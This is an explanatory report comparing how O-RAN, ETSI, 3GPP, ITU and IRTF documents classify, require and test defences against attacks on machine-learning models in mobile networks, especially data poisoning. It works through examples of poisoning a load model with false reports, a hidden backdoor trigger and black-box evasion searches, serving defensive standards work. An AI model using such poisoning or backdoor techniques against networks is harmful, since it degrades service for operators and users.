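| Threat entry | T-IMG-01 | T-AIML-DP-01 |
| Risk in version 5.00 | High | High |
| Requirements in the risk table | REQ-SEC-ALM-PKG-1 to 15 | None |
| Controls in the risk table | SEC-CTL-ALM-PKG-1 to 4 | None |
| Tests in ETSI's edition | Package signing, signature verification | "ML Data Poisoning" |
| Product certification | In preparation | In preparation |

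For software images, an engineer can start from the threat, look up fifteen requirements on protecting packages, and find tests for the signatures. The column is blank for all three data poisoning threats, including DP-01, and for all four input manipulation threats.

A requirement can exist despite the blank. The O-RAN ALLIANCE (2025) says its security group analysed AI threats from lists by OWASP and ENISA, sorted them with STRIDE and wrote new requirements as a result, including "data poisoning prevention". (The alliance counts 39 new threats, two more than the AI part of version 5.00 contains.) But the announcement gives only the requirements' headings, without their numbers or controls, so a vendor can't tell from it whether this requirement covers slow poisoning by an expert (DP-03) or only crude injection of bad data.

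Threats are also linked to requirements indirectly, through security principles. The threat report links threats to 17 principles, such as access control, secure storage and robustness, and an annex in ETSI's edition of the O-RAN requirements links those principles to requirements. None of the 17 principles is specific to AI. For data poisoning, this route would probably lead to rules about who may write to a database. Those rules would stop an intruder, but not an authorized phone that sends false reports.

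The older O-RAN documents that ETSI republished have a gap in a different place. The threat report has an entry for altered training data and the test specification has a clause on data poisoning, but the requirements have no clause on AI to connect them. A laboratory could fail a product on the test without being able to name the AI requirement it broke. The test clause also takes up at most a page, while the same document has ten separate tests for software bills of materials.

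### What the AI requirements cover

The O-RAN ALLIANCE's list of mandatory AI requirements had eight headings in March 2025. The 2026 update has 14. The new headings cover distillation, retraining, ensembles (groups of models that vote), explainable models, robust models, and hiding a model's energy use and timing. Where the 2025 list has "A1 authentication and authorization", which concerns the interface between the two RICs, the 2026 list has "AI authentication and authorization". One of these is presumably a typing error, but they would require different things.

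The table compares the 2026 headings with the 12 threat families in version 5.00. Some matches are debatable because the headings are short, and the full specification may cover more.

| Threat family | Closest requirement | What is missing or hard to test |
|---|---|---|
| Input manipulation | Data sanitisation, adversarial training | Plausible false reports from a phone with a valid subscription |
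| Data poisoning | Data poisoning prevention, secure data sourcing, ensembles | Backdoors with an unknown trigger |
| Membership inference | Differential privacy | How small the privacy budget has to be |
| Model stealing | Model confidentiality, authorisation | Copying from inputs and decisions that an application may read |
| Model inversion | Differential privacy, model confidentiality | How small the privacy budget has to be |
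| Supply chain | Secure data sourcing, general rules on signing and bills of materials | Faults from before the vendor signed the package |
| Output integrity | None in the AI list | Changes to an answer inside the controller |
| Model poisoning | Model integrity | Bad federated updates from a genuine participant |
| Model skewing | Data sanitisation | False feedback, for example through jamming |
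| Transfer learning | Secure data sourcing | Poisoned data at the company that trained the source model |
| Energy-latency | Energy and latency obfuscation | Inputs that slow the model down |
| Evasion | Adversarial training, distillation, robust models | Attacks that the vendor didn't train against |

General security rules fill some of these gaps. The alliance requires encryption and authentication on the A1 and E2 interfaces, which makes it harder to change a model's output on its way to the base station. It also requires alarms for abnormal resource use, which could reveal an input that slows a model down.

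A bigger weakness is that most of the headings name a method of defence instead of a result. A tester can easily confirm that a vendor used distillation, but that is weak evidence that the model resists attack. Chiejina and colleagues found distillation better than adversarial training for a jamming detector, and Gajjar and colleagues later found the opposite. The heading "Robust AI/ML models" does name a result, but it sets no threshold, so the vendor and the tester are left to argue about how robust the model must be.

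Some of the methods also work against one another. Retraining helps a model recover from an attack, but each round gives an attacker another opportunity to poison it. Ensembles limit the damage from poisoned records but use more energy. Operators need to know which defences suit which model, and they can't learn that from a single list of mandatory methods.

### Why it is hard to write a poisoning test

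A signature test has a clear result. The tester changes one byte of a package, and the system either refuses the package or installs it. The result of a poisoning test, however, depends on three choices: the attack, the share of false data and the level of damage that counts as failure.

The model in the earlier example switches a cell off when the average load falls below 59 percent. A tester might replace 20 of 1,000 reports of 60 percent with zeros and pass the product if the cell stays on. A vendor could pass this test by discarding every report below 30 percent. The product would still be easy to poison, because an attacker who replaced 40 of the reports with values of exactly 30 percent would bring the average down to 58.8 percent and switch the cell off.

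Backdoors are worse, because the tester doesn't know the trigger. Suppose the trigger is three consecutive load reports of 57, 66 and 57 percent. If loads are whole numbers from 0 to 100, there are

$$101^3=1{,}030{,}301$$

possible sequences of three reports. A tester who tried 10,000 different sequences would have about a 1 percent chance of including the right one. Real models take many more inputs, so blind searching is hopeless unless the tester has some idea of what the attacker would choose.

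ETSI's *Security Testing of AI* (2024) describes more sophisticated search methods, including the boundary attack and ZOO, which estimates a model's gradient from its outputs. Neither requires knowledge of the model's internals. Both are used to find inputs that fool a trained model, so they are better suited to testing for evasion than for poisoning. The report also describes measures of test thoroughness, such as neuron coverage, the share of a neural network's units that the tests activate. High coverage is weak evidence that a model has no backdoor, because a trigger may depend on a combination of units that the tests never activate together, even if they activate every unit separately.

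Chance adds another difficulty. Ericsson's *AI/ML security in mobile telecommunication networks* (2024) points out that AI systems are not deterministic and that models keep changing, which makes test results harder to assess. Two training runs on the same poisoned data can give different models because training usually starts from random parameters. Suppose a product fails in 10 percent of runs. A single run would pass it nine times out of ten. To have a 90 percent chance of seeing at least one failure, the laboratory would need 22 runs:

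$$1-0.9^{22}\approx 0.90$$

That may be affordable for a small load forecaster, but not for a large model.

One solution would be to divide "data poisoning prevention" into parts, several of which have a yes-or-no answer. A laboratory can check whether the training system rejects data from unauthenticated sources, records who changed each dataset, and can return to an earlier model. It can also check whether the vendor tests each new model on data that the training system can't alter. Resistance to false data has to be measured, and the result reported with the attack used, the share of false records and the number of runs. An operator could then see what the vendor had tested, which a simple "pass" wouldn't show.

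### Certification under NESAS

The GSMA, the trade association of mobile operators, runs the Network Equipment Security Assurance Scheme (NESAS). Auditors review how a vendor develops its products, and laboratories test the products against a security assurance specification (SCAS) for that type of equipment. 3GPP already has such specifications for its own network functions, including the 5G base station. Operators asked the O-RAN ALLIANCE for an equivalent, so that an outside laboratory could certify O-RAN equipment.

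The O-RAN ALLIANCE's security and testing groups began to define a programme in September 2024. Besides the assurance specifications, they planned an evaluation method and a statement by the vendor of what it has implemented. The alliance's 2026 update lists the programme among the achievements of 2025, as "established with GSMA NESAS", but also lists establishing it as a goal for 2026. Presumably the partners had agreed on the programme but hadn't finished the documents that laboratories need.

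The first specifications cover the radio unit, the distributed unit and the management system (SMO). This order suits operators who are buying radio equipment now, but it is less useful for AI. The SMO contains the non-real-time RIC, where much of the training takes place, so a poisoning test would naturally belong in the SMO specification. None of the three specifications is for the near-real-time RIC.

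Like a signature, a certificate covers only one version of a model, and an operator that retrains a handover model every week produces 52 versions a year. Certifying the training system makes more sense than certifying each model, because the system changes less often. But that certificate would not show what any particular model had learnt.

### A baseline for AI systems in general

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025) applies to AI systems in any industry and, unlike O-RAN's security documents, has no catalogue of threats. Its 13 principles cover five phases of a system's life (design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life). Each principle contains provisions, which use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, as 3GPP's specifications do.

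Most provisions also name who is responsible. Developers create or adapt a model, system operators deploy and maintain it, and data custodians control the permissions and integrity of its data. A mobile operator that trains its own handover model would have all three roles. If a vendor trained the model, the operator and vendor would share the roles and would need to set out the division in their contract.

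The provisions most relevant to data poisoning show how the standard works.

| Phase | Provision | Responsible | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Analyse threats and manage risks | Developers, system operators | Shall |
| Design | Cover data poisoning in the threat model | Developers, system operators | Should |
| Development | Check and clean data and inputs, and repeat this when the model learns from feedback | All three | Shall |
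| Development | Limit attacks through programming interfaces offered to outsiders, for example by restricting the rate of access | Developers | Shall |
| Development | Document where public training data came from | Developers | Shall |
| Development | Make sure that a known good state can be restored | System operators | Should |
| Deployment | Tell users how the system uses their data, including for retraining | System operators | Shall |
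| Maintenance | Log what the system and its users do | System operators | Shall |
| Maintenance | Analyse the logs for signs of poisoning | System operators | Should |
| End of life | Securely delete data and settings | Developers, system operators | Shall |

An organisation could therefore meet the standard by keeping logs without ever checking them for poisoning. The rule on public data is more realistic. ETSI acknowledges that developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if at all, so it requires them to keep records that allow a later investigation. It recommends noting at least the source and the date. If someone reports that a public dataset was poisoned in March, a developer with these records can check whether its own copy is older.

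That rule doesn't cover phone reports, the main source of data in a mobile network, because they aren't public data. The general rule on checking and cleaning inputs does cover them, and ETSI usefully repeats it for models that keep learning. But the rule doesn't specify what to check, so a simple range check might satisfy it.

Another provision fits networks badly. Developers have to create separate environments for development, and non-public training data is allowed only in the training and development environments. A base station that trains its own model on live measurements has training data inside the running network. An operator could argue that the station's training software counts as a separate environment, but the provision seems to be written for models that finish training before use begins.

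The hardest provision to test requires developers and system operators to ensure that their systems can withstand adversarial attacks, unexpected inputs and failures. No model can withstand every attack, and ETSI says that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems despite the controls. Under a more practical rule, developers who can't resolve a threat must tell the system operators, who must tell the users. A vendor that can't rule out a backdoor in a pretrained model would have to tell the operator, who could then limit what the model may do.

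ETSI adopted the standard on 8 December 2025, after publishing an earlier version as a technical specification in April. ETSI gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards of their own. Even after national adoption, companies follow a European Standard voluntarily unless a contract or regulation requires it. A companion document, TS 104 216, gives guidance on assessing whether a system conforms.

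### Studies at 3GPP

3GPP considered data poisoning early but left it to vendors. *Study on the security aspects of Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML)*, a November 2022 draft of 3GPP TR 33.877, examines models for saving energy, balancing load and improving handovers in the radio access network. One of the two issues it raises is privacy, because the data can include a phone's location and predicted route. Whether this needed new protection depended on which data another 3GPP group decided to send.

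The second issue is poisoning. Phones and base stations supply the training data, so an attacker who controls some of them could corrupt that data and cause outages or poor service. The attacker in the draft doesn't know which algorithm the network uses and may be unable to tell whether an attack has worked, much like the myopic attacker of Apruzzese and colleagues. The draft lists only "N/A" under potential security requirements. It explains that the effect of poisoning depends on the algorithm, which 3GPP doesn't standardise, and leaves countermeasures to the implementation.

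This is a good reason not to make one algorithmic defence mandatory, but it doesn't rule out requirements that would suit any algorithm, such as keeping an earlier model to restore or recording the data used in each training run. 3GPP's *Specification #: 33.877*, the catalogue entry for the study, lists no specification derived from it. This is consistent with the draft, though an empty field is weak evidence.

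Work on the core network had more effect. TR 33.738 studied the security of network automation, including federated learning between several NWDAFs and the sharing of stored models. TS 33.501, 3GPP's main security specification for 5G, now has rules on who may join a federated learning group and who may retrieve a stored model. These rules would keep out an impostor like the fake base stations in the Milan traffic experiment, but not a genuine participant that an attacker had taken over. A third study, TR 33.898, concerns AI applications that use the 5G network, so it is less relevant to models that control the network.

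Standards bodies are still deciding what to standardise for 6G. In 2025 the O-RAN ALLIANCE held a workshop on zero trust with 3GPP members and others. According to the alliance, the participants concluded that standards will need to address the security of evolving AI technologies in 6G.

### Drafts at the ITU and the IRTF

In June 2026, the ITU's security study group "determined" two relevant texts, X.2211 on AI systems in general and X.2212 on federated learning, meaning it considered them mature enough to consult member states about approval at a later meeting. The ITU still listed both as determined in August 2026, and the group had another meeting scheduled for 7 September. Approval would make them ITU Recommendations, which are voluntary unless a country writes them into its own rules.

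ITU-T's *Security requirements for artificial intelligence systems* (2026), the text of X.2211, was open only to registered ITU-T users at the determined stage, which makes it harder for outside researchers to point out gaps before approval. X.2212 could be more useful for networks than X.2211, because published attacks on federated learning have done some of the most damage and O-RAN's requirements for it are thin. The same meeting determined texts on auditing software supply chains and on zero trust in telecommunication networks, so an operator may eventually need four ITU documents to cover one handover model.

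François and colleagues wrote a July 2026 draft for the Internet Research Task Force that is informational and doesn't propose a standard. Its security section is a short guide to the questions an operator should ask before deploying a model. They suggest listing what an attacker could learn, such as the training data or the algorithm's settings, and what the attacker could do, such as inserting false data or querying the model. They warn that the threats grow when different organisations control different parts of a distributed system. The defences they suggest include authenticating participants, having several parties vote on a result, and limiting queries.

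They also recommend safeguards that discard impossible outputs, whether an attack or an ordinary mistake caused them. Formal verification, which proves that a system satisfies a stated rule, could help detect such outputs. This is useful for standards because a rule such as "never allocate more bandwidth than the link can carry" is much easier to test than "resist poisoning".

The IETF's *AI/ML security privacy implications* (2025), an Internet-Draft on mobile networks, has the narrower purpose of identifying security and privacy issues that may need new protocol work. It has no more authority than any other Internet-Draft.

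### How the documents compare

| Document | Status | Classes used | Binding force |
|---|---|---|---|
| O-RAN threat report, version 5.00 | Technical report, since revised | 12 AI families, sorted by STRIDE | None |
| O-RAN security requirements, version 14.0 | Specification, February 2026 | 14 headings, mostly methods of defence | For vendors that claim to conform, or by contract |
| ETSI's edition of the O-RAN threat report, TR 104 106 | Technical report, June 2025, from an older version | Three machine learning threats | None |
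| ETSI's telecom report, TR 104 051 | Technical report, June 2025 | Five classes from NIST | None |
| ETSI's AI baseline, EN 304 223 | European Standard, December 2025 | Life-cycle phases and roles, with a few named attacks | Voluntary, unless a law or contract requires it |
| 3GPP's radio study, TR 33.877 | Draft, November 2022 | Privacy and data poisoning | None |
| 3GPP's security specification, TS 33.501 | Specification | Rules for network functions, no classes of AI attack | For vendors that claim to conform, or by contract |
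| ITU-T X.2211 and X.2212 | Determined, June 2026 | Draft text of X.2211 restricted to ITU-T users | None before approval, voluntary afterwards |
| IRTF draft by François and colleagues | Informational draft, July 2026 | Examples sorted by the attacker's knowledge | None |

The most detailed classifications of attacks are in documents with no binding force, while the documents vendors must follow hardly classify attacks at all. This division is partly sensible, because a threat report can speculate in a way that a specification can't. But it only works if someone maintains the links between the two kinds of document, and for data poisoning in O-RAN those links are hard to follow.

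### One taxonomy or several?

A shared taxonomy would make the links between threats, requirements and tests easier to maintain. At present, even "data poisoning" varies in scope. ETSI's AI baseline defines it as introducing malicious data into training datasets. That definition doesn't cover an attacker who deletes all the records of dropped calls, although a handover model trained on the remaining data would learn something false. In O-RAN's catalogue, one doctored dataset can fit at least five entries. A vendor could therefore truthfully tell an operator that it had tested for data poisoning when its test was much narrower than the operator meant.

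Common classes would also save work. Comparing nine documents directly requires 36 mappings, one for each pair. If each document referred to the same core list, nine mappings would be enough. A laboratory could reuse a test for several standards, and operators could compare incident reports, which might eventually give the risk ratings a better basis.

One argument for having several taxonomies is that people use them for different purposes. An O-RAN engineer needs to know which component is at risk, a buyer using ETSI's baseline needs to know who is responsible, and a researcher needs to know what the attacker can see. A single table with all of this would be very large, and most users would ignore most of its columns.

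A single taxonomy could also spread its mistakes. Any standard that relied on NIST's 2025 edition alone, for example, would leave out malicious code in model files. Several independent lists give people a chance to notice such omissions. Suppose one team lists 30 threats, another lists 24, and 20 appear on both lists. If the teams worked independently, a standard estimate of the total is

$$\frac{30\times 24}{20}=36$$

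Together the teams found 34 threats, so they probably missed about two. The estimated total is too low if the teams copied from the same sources, because their lists then overlap more than independent ones would. This is roughly true of the taxonomies here, since O-RAN's families follow OWASP's list and ETSI's classes follow NIST's. Having several taxonomies therefore protects less against missed threats than their number suggests.

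A small shared core with separate documents built on it would probably work better. The core would need only a name, a definition and a permanent identifier for each attack, along with a rule for deciding difficult cases. Each body could add its own columns for components, roles or tests. Specifications would cite a fixed release, as they already have to with MITRE ATLAS. Someone would have to maintain the core, and no body is the obvious choice. NIST's classes are widely borrowed but aren't specific to networks, and the O-RAN ALLIANCE knows the components but covers only one part of the network.

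The O-RAN ALLIANCE could start on its own by entering the right requirement numbers beside each AI threat in its risk table, which already has a column for them. A vendor could then trace data poisoning to its requirements as easily as it can trace a tampered software image.
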